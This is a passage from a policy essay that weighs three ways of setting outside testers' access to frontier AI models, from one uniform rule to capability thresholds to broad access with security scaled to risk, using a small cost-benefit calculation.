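The simplest policy is to apply the same rule to every model. Apollo Research, for example, proposes giving outside testers the same access as the developer's own testers. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, is a more modest example. Charnock and colleagues describe it as setting minimum conditions, including enough technical access to assess whatever the tester is examining.

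A single rule is predictable, and a developer can't avoid it by claiming that its latest model is a special case. But it treats a minor update the same as a model with a Critical rating. A rule strict enough for Astra would make testing the minor update needlessly expensive, and loosening it to suit the update would probably make it too lax for Astra.

A second policy is to narrow access once a model passes a capability threshold. OpenAI came closest to this when it initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity uses to a few customers. Applied to testers, the policy would lower *q* by reducing the number of logins, but it would also lower *d* when a missed danger could do the most harm.

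This policy also depends on knowing when a model has passed the threshold, and the most reliable way to find out is to test the model without safeguards. AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy shows that experts can easily misjudge what the next model will do. A developer could narrow access as soon as it suspects that a model is close to the threshold, but fewer outsiders could then check whether that suspicion was right.

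The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, says outside assessments are particularly valuable for models that are approaching a threshold or have reached it. It thinks a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far below a threshold, and suggests adding tests that outsiders design themselves as a model gets closer.

Charnock and colleagues go further and propose deeper access as models improve:

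- black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models
- grey-box access for significant jumps in capability
- white-box access for the largest jumps, or when the decision to release depends on the results.

Charnock and colleagues want testers to have helpful-only models even at the first of these levels, whereas the Frontier Model Forum says only that such a version may help. A developer could follow the Forum's advice by letting outsiders review its methods and rerun its tests, without giving them a helpful-only model.

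The third policy keeps access broad but requires better security as models become more dangerous. Hurel and colleagues support a similar approach, in which developers and testers agree on common tiers of access, with controls in proportion to the risk. Anthropic's rules for outside cyber tests follow the same principle, because they apply to testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

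Suppose a new model raises *q* to 4% while *d* is 2%, so access is worthwhile only if *L* is less than half of *B*. If better security brings *q* back to 1%, the limit returns to twice *B*. But if the new security requirements are so expensive that half the useful testers give up, *d* falls to 1% and the limit is only *B*. The policy still helps, but the limit is half what it would be if those testers had stayed.

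The third policy is the best of the three, provided the developer pays for much of the added security. Otherwise small teams would drop out, and it would end up much like the second.

The requirements should also depend on the subject and the model's age. Anyone using Astra with the cyber safeguards off would face the strictest conditions, while most biology tests would have roughly the conditions that applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. Once an open-weight model can hack as well as Astra, OpenAI could relax Astra's cyber conditions and keep them for newer models that are still ahead.
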